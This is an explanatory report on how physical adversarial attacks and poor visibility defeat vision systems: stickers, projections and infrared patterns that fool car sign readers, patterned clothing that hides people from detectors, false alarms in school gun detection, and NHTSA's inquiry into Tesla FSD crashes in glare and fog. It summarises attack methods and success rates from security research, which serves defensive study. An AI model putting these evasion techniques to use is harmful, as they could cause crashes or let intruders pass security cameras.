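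The team expected fewer than 5% of the designs to work on the car, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive. So they showed about 1,500 designs on a television screen, photographed them from different positions and ran the photographs through a second model. About 100 designs fooled that model in more than 90% of the views where it could read the original sign. The team picked some of these by hand, printed them and put them up around a test track in Israel's Negev desert. The car then drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h.

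About 40% of the printed signs fooled the sign reader, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. The team counted an attack as successful if the car reported the false speed limit the team had chosen or if the sign reader froze for about a minute, and as a failure if the car ignored the sign. They had not expected the freezes and could not explain them.

The 40% success rate applies only to designs that had passed the selection. If the 100 finalists had fooled the car at the same rate as the printed ones, and the other 1,400 designs had all failed, only about 40 of the 1,500 designs, or 2.7%, would have worked. A patient attacker could make the same selection, so the 40% figure is still relevant to security. But it comes from one car, with software that is now at least seven years old.

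In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues fooled driver assistance systems with "phantoms", images of people and signs shown by projectors and a digital billboard. A Tesla Model X braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road, and a Mobileye 630, a camera system that warns drivers, reported a projected road sign. Gupta and Passerone warn in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that phantoms could make a car brake suddenly or exceed the speed limit.

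The 2020 demonstrations covered only two products, and their software has probably changed since. Projected images can be easy to see, but an attacker can show one too briefly for a driver to notice.

In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab found that stickers on the road could make a Tesla detect a lane that wasn't there, but Morgulis and colleagues noted that the lab had not yet shown this in real driving conditions. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected fake lane lines in front of small robot cars moving at 1 to 2 metres per second. The lines appeared five seconds into each 13-second run and pulled the steering well away from its normal course. The robots steered by a single camera, so the test shows how a false image can affect steering when no other sensor can contradict the camera.

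### Four cars on sale

Wang and colleagues presented their study at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. By agreement with the manufacturers, they say only that the four were among these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that had already transferred from one model to another in physical tests: RP2 (the 2018 sticker method), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the original authors' advice. In the same setting as the original tests, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time for RP2 (63.5% in the original paper), 84.5% for SIB (60.5%) and 98.7% for FTE (98.8%). The failures that followed are therefore unlikely to be due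 to poor copies.

The team designed each of three attacks on two freely available detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed patches for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. One car could recognize both signs, one could recognize only stop signs, and two could recognize only speed limit signs, giving five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors for each pair, this made 30 combinations.

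The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres away, beyond its normal detection range, and drove past the sign at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show a stop sign before reaching it or a speed limit sign on passing it. Without an attack, the cars showed the sign on every drive.

| Car | Sign | Combinations tried | Combinations that worked | Does the car keep this sign in memory? |
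|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |

The attacks succeeded on 6 of 90 drives, or 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on unfamiliar models. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car on all three drives. One used RP2, which had the lowest published success rate on unfamiliar models, so a commercial sign reader can be more vulnerable than a laboratory model. FTE failed on all four cars, although it had the highest published rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had also reported fooling an unnamed car.

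Three drives are too few to give a reliable success rate for any one combination. An attack that works 40% of the time would succeed on all three drives about 6% of the time and fail on all three about 22% of the time. The 28 unsuccessful combinations are better evidence together, with no successes in 84 drives. If they all had the same true success rate, it would probably be below 4%. The researchers considered making 30 drives per combination, but this would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the light would have changed too much for a fair comparison.

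Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high because they counted sales for all five brands on the list, including the one they did not test, and assumed that a single model represents everything its brand sells.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

To find out why the attacks did so badly, the team parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one to three seconds and then hid the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving the car past the sign's location. In every trial, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. C2 kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed the location, and all three cars displayed the speed limit when they reached it. C1 never behaved as if the hidden stop sign were still there.

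Wang and colleagues call this design spatial memorization. These sign readers kept a sign in memory until the car had driven past it, whereas an ordinary tracker drops an object after about three seconds without a detection. This is sensible, since a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks the view of it.

One detection is enough for the car to store a sign in memory. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work whenever the car could detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear only has to work once.

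As a simplified example, suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment has to work 20 times in a row:

0.9^20 = 0.12, or about 12%

An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment fails overall only if it fails 20 times in a row:

1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88, or about 88%

Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. The tester divides the approach to the sign into equal stretches and measures how often the attack works in each one. In a slightly simplified notation,

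SysHA = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^k

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^k

k = d / (n × v × t)

- f₁ to fₙ are the shares of video frames in which the attack works in each stretch.
- n is the number of stretches.
- d is the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign.
- v is the car's speed.
- t is the shortest time the system needs to detect and store a sign.
- k is the resulting number of chances to store the sign in each stretch.

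In the team's tests against a detector whose inner workings the attacker knew, SIB hid a stop sign in 84.6% of frames over the last five metres, and in 56.6%, 82.0%, 99.2%, 100% and 100% of frames in the five-metre stretches farther back. These rates average 87.1%, but to keep the sign hidden for the whole approach, the attack must succeed at every opportunity the car has to store it. At 10 metres per second, a car that needs half a second to store a sign gets one opportunity per stretch, and multiplying the six rates gives a 39% probability that the sign stays hidden. If the car needs only a quarter of a second, it gets two opportunities per stretch and the probability falls to 15%.

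The true storage time is unknown, though the parked-car tests showed that one second is enough. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged their results over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25 to 35 mph. For each attack, the table compares the SysHA with the average share of frames in which the attack hid the sign.

| Attack | Known detector, frames | Known detector, SysHA | Six unfamiliar detectors, frames | Six unfamiliar detectors, SysHA |
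|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Oddly, RP2 and FTE have a higher SysHA on the unfamiliar detectors than on the known one. Because SysHA is a product, very weak performance in one distance range is enough to make it low, and both attacks had such a range on the known detector. RP2 worked in only 10% of frames between five and ten metres, and FTE in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. The figures for unfamiliar detectors are averages over six models, so one or two that are easy to fool could raise them.

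Appearing attacks have higher success rates at the system level than at the frame level. On the known detector, SIB's appearing attack worked in only about a third as many frames as its hiding attack, but its system-level success rate (SysAA) was 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for the hiding attack (SysHA). On unfamiliar detectors, the system-level rates were 64.2% for the appearing attack and 12.4% for the hiding attack.

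The formulas probably exaggerate the difference because they treat the chances as independent. A pattern that fools a detector at one moment will often fool it a twentieth of a second later, so 20 chances may be equivalent to only a few independent ones.

The car park tests may also have made hiding a sign look harder than it is on a road, because the slow-moving test cars had far more time than usual to detect it. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four seconds at 30 mph.

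Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. C1 resisted all six even though it doesn't keep stop signs in memory, and C2, which does, was the only car that any attack fooled. Differences between the cars' own detectors and the two open models probably matter at least as much.

### Fake signs that look like street art

Wang and colleagues tested appearing attacks only on open models. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with that study, tested them on commercially available cars. Its method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that a detector classifies as a road sign but that people are supposed to take for a logo or street art. Such a picture could be on a billboard or a T-shirt, so the attacker doesn't have to touch a real sign.

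The researchers drove two cars from leading brands past their pictures on a sunny afternoon. One picture was meant to pass as a 5 km/h speed limit sign and another as a warning about children crossing. They placed the picture either straight ahead or off to the side and made ten drives for each arrangement. They cleared each car's memory between drives so that a success on one drive could not carry over to the next. The cars displayed the false sign on 97% of the drives.

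The gap between 97% here and 6.67% in the earlier study fits the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one. But the two studies used different attack methods and signs, and possibly different cars, so memory may explain only part of the gap.

The team recorded what the two cars displayed but not whether they slowed down. To study braking, Ma and colleagues used a driving simulator. The simulated car stopped for their fake stop sign in all ten runs but never stopped for three older designs. The researchers attributed this mainly to detectors recognising the older designs only at short distances, which left the car too little time to react.

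In outdoor tests on open detectors, the pictures had an average success rate of 83.3%. The fake speed limit worked in at least 96% of cases on sunny days, cloudy days and at night. The fake stop sign was less reliable, and its success rate fell from 85.4% of frames on sunny days to 47.8% at night. Even the night rate would almost certainly be enough to fool a car with memory, because the car would store the sign after one detection. The fake stop sign also fooled six detectors it was not designed on, with success rates from 64% to 100%.

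The DiffSign pictures look natural only in comparison with earlier attacks. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, though the figure was 12% to 18% for older designs that people didn't mistake for signs. A driver might well find such a picture strange, but would have little reason to connect it with the car's behaviour.

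There is less evidence from the road about patches designed to transfer between detectors. In the digital tests described earlier, Zhu and colleagues' AdvAD method lowered average precision by only about four percentage points more than an older patch designed on a single detector.

Zhu and colleagues also printed their patches and photographed them with real vehicles and people. Detectors missed these objects in the published pictures, which is evidence that the effect can survive printing. However, the paper gives no success rates for the physical tests, and the pictures are little help in estimating how often the patch would hide a vehicle from a car on the road.

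### Light that drivers can't see

Some car cameras have no filter to block near-infrared light, partly because a filter makes them work less well in the dark. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) projected infrared patterns onto road signs to make software misread them. In one test, they tried to make the software read a 100 km/h limit as 30 km/h.

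The researchers mounted a camera in a car and drove towards the signs from 30 metres away. The table shows the share of video frames in which each attack worked.

| Intended error | At 10 km/h | At 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| A speed limit passes as a lower one | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| A speed limit passes as a higher one | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| A stop sign passes as a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| A sign passes as any other sign | 84.8% | 84.4% |
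| The detector misses the sign | 79.8% | 85.7% |

These are high rates for a moving car, but the researchers used their own camera and models, not a production sign reader. The attack also depends on fairly dim surroundings. The signs in the physical tests received about 1,000 lux, while Wang and colleagues measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux on sunny afternoons. In simulations by Zimmer and colleagues, the success rate for making speed limit signs read as the lowest limit fell from 96% at 10 lux to 41% at 4,000 lux.

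A car that remembered the signs it had detected would avoid some of these errors. At 30 km/h, the hiding attack worked in 85.7% of frames. If each frame were independent, the attack would hide the sign in all of 20 frames only about 5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues explain that when a car misreads one sign as another, the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory. If the first reading stays, the attacker has to fool the car when it first detects the sign from far away. If later readings replace it, the car follows the last speed limit it reads before passing the sign. They did not test which rule the cars follow.

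That rule would matter a great deal for an attack described by Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*. They placed a spinning infrared display in front of a sign to produce a flickering pattern that only a camera can detect. Unlike a sticker, the display can be switched on for one particular car. The team filmed signs from fixed distances of 5 to 20 metres and ran the videos through two models trained on German road signs.

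The models misread the stop sign in 41% to 100% of frames, depending on the model, pattern and distance. With the largest display, they misread a 30 km/h sign in 56% to 100% of frames at 20 metres but only 2% to 17% at five metres. An approaching car might misread the speed limit at first and read it correctly just before passing. With the same display attached but switched off, both models read both signs correctly in every frame.

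The attack doesn't work in bright daylight because a camera's exposure is then too short to capture the whole pattern. At night, with the sign lit by car headlights, it was more successful at close range than in the main tests. Kühr and colleagues did not try it on a production car.

Ordinary light can also cause errors. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which sunlight reflected off a round mirror made software misread a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. In another, reflective patches disrupted sign recognition when headlights shone on them at night, but were hard to notice by day.

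### From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

A wrong detection does no harm unless it changes what the vehicle or its driver does. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace the steps from detection to action in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, drones and ground robots. A different review, from 2022, has the same short title. The table applies the 2025 review's reasoning to a self-driving car and a patch that hides a stop sign from the car's detector.

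| Stage | What the stage does | What could stop the error |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Links detections from frame to frame | The camera detects the sign in a few frames, and the tracker keeps it |
| Sensor fusion | Combines the camera with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light | Another sensor contradicts the camera |
| Map | Supplies the positions of known signs | The map already contains the stop sign |
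| Planning | Decides whether to brake, steer or continue | The car has to stop anyway, for example behind another car |

Radar and lidar can detect a pedestrian or a lorry that the camera has missed, but they are little help in reading a sign. *SoK* lists a lack of map data and the right traffic situation as the main conditions for a sign attack to work. The attack then results in the car breaking a traffic rule, but a collision also requires another road user to be in the way.

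It is unclear how much maps protect ordinary cars. Wang and colleagues checked the official websites and manuals of the 13 brands with sign readers and, for 12 of them, found no evidence that the sign reader uses anything except the camera. Zimmer and colleagues add that maps are often missing or out of date for new roads and construction zones, and they expect that even a car with a correct map would brake if its camera reported a 20 km/h limit where the map lists 80.

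Later stages can also make an error worse. *SoK* gives the example of an attacker who uses laser pulses to make a lidar detect a vehicle that isn't there. Modern sensors make it difficult to create a false vehicle within five metres of the car. But if the attacker can create a moving one farther away, the car's prediction software may calculate that the false vehicle is about to cross the car's path, and the car may brake hard.

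Two specialists drew up the chain of errors for each attack by hand and settled their disagreements, and 15 others gave feedback. The resulting list of conditions has no probabilities, so a manufacturer can use it to decide where to look for weaknesses, but not to estimate how likely an attack is to cause an accident.

In a car with driver assistance, the driver can also catch some of the system's errors. A person can usually still recognise a stop sign with stickers on it, and can ignore a false speed limit on the dashboard. The driver offers less protection if the car brakes by itself, because the braking may begin before the driver can react.

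None of these studies traces a crash on a public road to an altered sign or a projected image. Gupta and Passerone mention a fatal crash in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot and a collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber hit a pedestrian. They cite both as examples of unreliable vision systems, not of attacks.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no such crash has happened. Investigators could find a sticker on a sign afterwards, but a projected image or an infrared pattern disappears when the attacker turns it off. The only trace might be in the car's video, if the car saved it.

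## How have security cameras missed people or mistaken objects for weapons?

Some security cameras run software that alerts a guard when it detects a person in a closed area or a gun in someone's hand. Researchers have studied how this kind of software misses people mostly by designing patterns to fool freely available models. The best-documented false alarms come from schools, where nobody was trying to fool the software.

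### The 2019 patch

In 2019, Thys and colleagues printed a square patch, about 40 cm wide, that a person held in front of their body. They designed it to hide people from YOLOv2, an open detector that is now long out of date. In the digital test described earlier, YOLOv2 found only 26% of the people it had found without the patch.

The evidence for the printed patch is weaker. The team filmed people holding it and reported that it worked "quite well", but gave no success rate. In the digital test, the patch tended to fail when it was not centred on the person, so an intruder would have to hold it in the right place and keep it turned towards the camera.

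### From cardboard to clothing

Thys and colleagues suggested printing a similar pattern on a T-shirt, and other researchers soon tried it. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes patches on shirts and a design with separate patches for the face, arms and legs. Clothing leaves the wearer's hands free and can carry a pattern on every side.

A pattern meant to fool a detector is also harder to use on clothing than on a road sign. A stop sign is flat, rigid and always the same shape, so an attacker knows exactly where the pattern will be. People differ in size, pose and clothes, and they turn their backs to the camera. Cloth also folds as the wearer moves, hiding some of the pattern and tilting the rest, and an arm may cover another part. Distance weakens the pattern further, as it does with any printed patch.

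Recent designs handle these problems much better. *AdvTiles* (2026) compared clothes covered in a computed pattern with ordinary camouflage and with clothes from an earlier attack, AdvCaT. The new pattern worked more than 90% of the time at most angles around the wearer. AdvCaT's success varied widely with the angle, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, so a busy pattern alone does not explain the result.

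*VFACamou* (2026) tested printed patterns outdoors in several poses and at several distances, and defines success as the share of video frames in which the detector misses the person. This rate doesn't show how often an intruder would get past a camera, because that also depends on the product's alarm rule. Suppose a person is in view for 100 frames, and the clothing has a 90% chance of hiding them in each frame, independently of the others. If one detection were enough to raise an alarm, the person would almost certainly set it off. If the alarm needed detections in three consecutive frames, the person would avoid setting it off about 92% of the time. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) therefore aims to hide the wearer across a whole video sequence.

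### Cameras that also see heat

Thermal cameras record heat radiation instead of visible light, so a pattern made only of coloured ink may have little effect on them. An attacker has to change how much heat a surface appears to give off. *AdvDyn* (2026) does this with a patch based on emissivity, which is how readily a material gives off heat radiation.

Some detectors combine a thermal image with an ordinary one. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) tested clothes designed to evade detection in both images at once. Volunteers in groups of two to four wore these clothes, ordinary clothes, or clothes with a random visible and thermal pattern, or held a patch from an earlier attack. The designed clothes evaded several detectors that combine the two images in different ways, across varied scenes, angles and distances.

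The random pattern is a useful control because unusual materials might confuse a thermal detector whatever their design. The researchers left two earlier attacks out of their comparison because they could not get the special materials needed to reproduce them.

This is fairly good evidence that adding a thermal camera does not by itself stop such attacks, at least on research models. The team collected images and ran the detectors on them afterwards, as most tests in this field do. With an open model, researchers can compute a pattern from the model's inner workings and others can repeat the test, whereas an installed product usually shows only whether it raised an alarm. The success rates for clothing, like other results on open models, can't be applied to a particular shop or warehouse.

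### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while he and three friends waited for a lift home from football practice. Omnilert's gun detection software, which was analysing video from the school's cameras, reported a possible weapon. About 20 minutes later, armed police arrived and handcuffed him.

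News reports at first blamed the crisp packet. Tsui and Sottile wrote in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that the system had flagged an empty bag. According to a later report by Maryland's inspector general for education, quoted in The Banner, a local news outlet, the camera had filmed Allen holding an unidentified item near his hip or pocket, at a slight angle and sticking out slightly beyond his fingers. The report attributed the alert to the position and angle of his hand. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag, among other things. Both explanations could be right, since a shiny object held like a gun is more likely to trigger a false alert than an object with only one of those features. Finding out which mattered more would require running the software again on altered versions of the image.

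According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the students allege in their lawsuit that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Omnilert's monitoring staff then looked at the alert and forwarded it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the next few minutes.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sent the alert |
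| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police department representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers had reached the right decision 17 minutes before police arrived, but the original alert had gone to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the image on a phone. The inspector general said that viewing an alert this way could make a user overlook its cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

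The students' complaint describes at least six police cars and eight officers, several with guns drawn. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the officers handcuffed and searched all four boys, and that one officer then said, "It's the Omnilert." The students sued Omnilert, the county, and school and police officials in November 2026. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review.

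That defence is partly right, because the review did catch the error. But if the same alert also goes to people who are not supposed to act on it, any of them might do so by mistake. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff read them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages.

All four students are Black, and Allen's grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias because the software detects objects and does not use a person's race. This is a weak argument, because software can have different error rates for different groups even when race is not an input. A better test would compare false alarm rates between racial groups for students holding the same objects. It would still not show whether the principal would have reported white students, which the grandfather also asked.

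### Why almost all alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if real guns are rare enough. Suppose a school district's cameras film a million handheld objects in a year, and five of them are guns. The software detects 90% of guns and wrongly flags one harmless object in 1,000. On average, it will flag 4.5 guns and about 1,000 harmless objects, so about one alarm in 220 is real.

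In general,

share of alarms that are real = (p × r) / [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of objects that are guns, r is the share of guns that the software detects and f is the share of harmless objects that it wrongly flags. Detecting every gun would barely help, because it would raise the share of real alarms only from 0.45% to 0.5%. Wrongly flagging one object in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000 would raise it to 4.3%.

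The same detector would look excellent in a laboratory. In a test on 500 pictures of guns and 500 of harmless objects, it would flag 450 of the guns and an average of 0.5 harmless objects. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, would be 99.9%. A confidence score can mislead in the same way. If the software was trained on pictures in which guns were common, a score of 90% may greatly overstate the chance that a camera outside a school has seen a gun.

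Human reviewers make the reports that reach police much more reliable. If they reject 99% of the false alarms in the example and pass on 95% of the real ones, police receive about ten false reports and four real ones a year. But most of the people police respond to are still unarmed, and reviewers have to stay alert while checking hundreds of harmless images for every gun.

Matthews reports that in Baltimore County's schools, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the school system over two years required a call to police. If both figures cover the same alerts, then for every 10,000 objects flagged, the school system received about 400 alerts, and fewer than four of them required a call to police.

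The lawsuit's claim that more than 99% of alerts were false, based on the 1% figure, is overstated because some alerts involved replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look. A realistic toy gun may not require the police, but flagging one is roughly what the school bought the detector to do. The figures also can't show how many guns the cameras missed, since a missed gun produces no alert.

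### Tests with real guns

One security camera system's failure to detect a gun became known after a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killed a 16-year-old girl and then himself in January 2025. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, the school's Omnilert system was running but gave no alert before the shooting began, and the company has said that the gunman was not close enough to the cameras. An injured student sued in May 2026, arguing that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed how much its software depends on distance, lighting, camera placement and how visible the weapon is.

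A school district had encountered similar problems more than two years earlier. In EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022*, armed police officers walked in front of the district's cameras in the early morning, before and after full daylight.

| Camera | Detections | The tester's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| School car park, first camera | 0 | Missed an officer holding up a gun well within the advertised range |
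| School car park, second camera | 2, both after the low light had passed | Too few, since an officer carried a rifle there for a long time |
| District office entrance | 3 | Slow alerts, and far fewer than expected |
| District office lobby | 7 | Far fewer than expected |

The first camera also missed a more distant officer with a rifle, which the tester thought was understandable. The officer appeared at about 20 pixels per foot, and at that scale an eight-inch handgun would be only 13 pixels long.

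The test is valuable because it used a commercial product, real weapons and the customer's own cameras. But the district did not count how many times the software could have detected a gun, so the results don't give a miss rate. The test was also not designed to measure false alarms, and the software may have improved in the four years since.

Published error rates for weapon detectors come mostly from collections of test images. *AI gun detection cover*, a blog post by the software company Fora Soft, cites a 2025 survey in which detectors found 83% to 97% of weapons, and 78% to 99.5% of their detections were correct. The blog is a weak source, and even if its numbers are right, a much smaller share of detections would be correct in a building where guns are rare. The ACLU has complained that the public lacks full information about such products' errors. It reports that Evolv, which makes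 walk-through weapon scanners, refused to let the security research firm IPVM buy one for testing.

Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, writes that one district's system identified six real firearms. This shows the technology can find guns, but a buyer would also need to know how many guns the system missed and how many false alarms it raised alongside those six detections.

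### The case against Evolv

Evolv's Express weapons scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects that people carry through it, as Ferguson (2024) explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. Unlike a camera, it can therefore find a gun under a coat. But only metal sets it off, according to a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint quoted by the digital rights group EFF.

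The FTC took action against Evolv in November 2024, alleging that the company had falsely advertised that its Express scanner would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners. In October 2022, one reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of the people scanned, a school with 1,000 students would have to stop about 500 of them every morning.

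Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 to catch more knives, but warned that it would still miss some, cause more false alarms and might require more staff. The setting thus undermined the company's other selling point, that schools would need fewer people than with metal detectors.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. The settlement forbids Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, including their false alarm rates, and requires it to let certain schools cancel their contracts. It does not set a minimum accuracy for the scanners.

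TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School switched off Wi-AI, a newer sensor system it had agreed to help train, because the system kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

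## What happens when glare, fog or darkness defeats a vehicle's cameras?

Ordinary glare, fog and dust have been linked to more crashes on public roads than altered signs have. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls, has counted nine crashes in which a Tesla drove into poor visibility with its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software switched on. One of them killed a pedestrian. Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system, so the driver remains responsible. The system uses only cameras to monitor the road.

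### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024 after finding four such crashes, described in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). By March 2026, nine crashes had killed one person and injured another, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed that first stage. NHTSA began a more detailed stage, engineering analysis EA26002, the same day. Its opening document widened the scope from about 2.4 million vehicles to 3,203,754.

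The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023 on a highway in Arizona. Johna Story, 71, had got out of her car to help direct traffic after an earlier crash, at a spot where sun glare was affecting drivers' view. A Model Y with FSD switched on hit her at high speed. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026) that her family settled with Tesla in June 2026 on undisclosed terms.

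NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions impairing its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency's questions revealed more crashes in similar environments, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles can't be turned into a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far those vehicles drove with FSD on. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, but those figures would not show how many of the miles were driven in fog or glare. NHTSA also believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told it that limitations in the company's data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that it has not added to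 the nine.

### Noticing that the camera can't see

An object detector returns an empty list of boxes when it finds nothing, whether the road is clear or sun glare has hidden a lorry from the camera. The rest of the driving software therefore needs another way to tell a clear road from a useless image.

Tesla developed what it calls a degradation detection system when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. The software is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor to drive on and warn the driver in time to take over.

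Losing the camera view and failing to detect that loss are separate faults that need different fixes. A camera that handles glare better would lose its view less often. Better degradation detection would not restore the view, but it would give the driver a chance to act. The driver may still see well with sunglasses and a sun visor, or may at least know to slow down. Without a warning, the driver has no reason to suspect that the system can no longer detect what is visible through the windshield.

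The warning must also come early enough for the driver to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, towards a stationary vehicle that its cameras can't see. If the driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car covers 58 metres before braking and another 60 while stopping. The alert must therefore come at least 118 metres before the obstacle, which is about four seconds away at that speed. If it came only one second before impact, the car would hit the obstacle before the driver began to brake.

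In 2024 NHTSA was investigating whether FSD failed "to react appropriately" to poor visibility. By 2026 the alleged defect was that FSD failed to detect when its cameras were degraded and to warn the driver. NHTSA could therefore find a defect in the warning without first deciding whether a car can drive safely on cameras alone.

Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after it reported that crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency's concerns cover both the original system and the updated one.

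In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In several, it asked how long the software takes to recognise a problem after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long the driver has before the system switches itself off. NHTSA also asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

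NHTSA also asked about Tesla's 2024 decision to turn the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove the chime. Tesla's reasons are not public, but a maker could soften such an alert to keep drivers from learning to ignore it. If the cameras are rarely impaired, most alerts may be false, as with gun detection in schools, and drivers would soon disregard a loud red warning. But drivers can easily miss a quiet yellow alert when the cameras really are impaired, so the change needs the evidence NHTSA requested about how drivers respond.

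NHTSA also asked about false alarms, including any changes that reduced needless braking and whether those changes made the software miss more real hazards. On the day it sent the letter, the agency closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

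A driver's readiness to intervene also depends on what Tesla has told them. NHTSA listed 15 public statements and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD's struggles with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions".

NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026). Tesla had to answer most of the questions by 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA (2026) gave it until 23 September to answer the question about false braking. At that point the agency had neither ordered a recall nor concluded that the cars were defective.

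### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar?

NHTSA also wrote in its letter that Tesla had given it an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency said the document appeared "particularly relevant" to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and demanded the emails, tests and data behind it.

Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, which pass through fog and dust and are unaffected by the sun's glare. Lidar, which uses laser light, works in the dark but can lose range in thick fog. Fortune (2024) reported that nearly all other companies developing self-driving vehicles use both alongside cameras to improve sensing in darkness and poor visibility.

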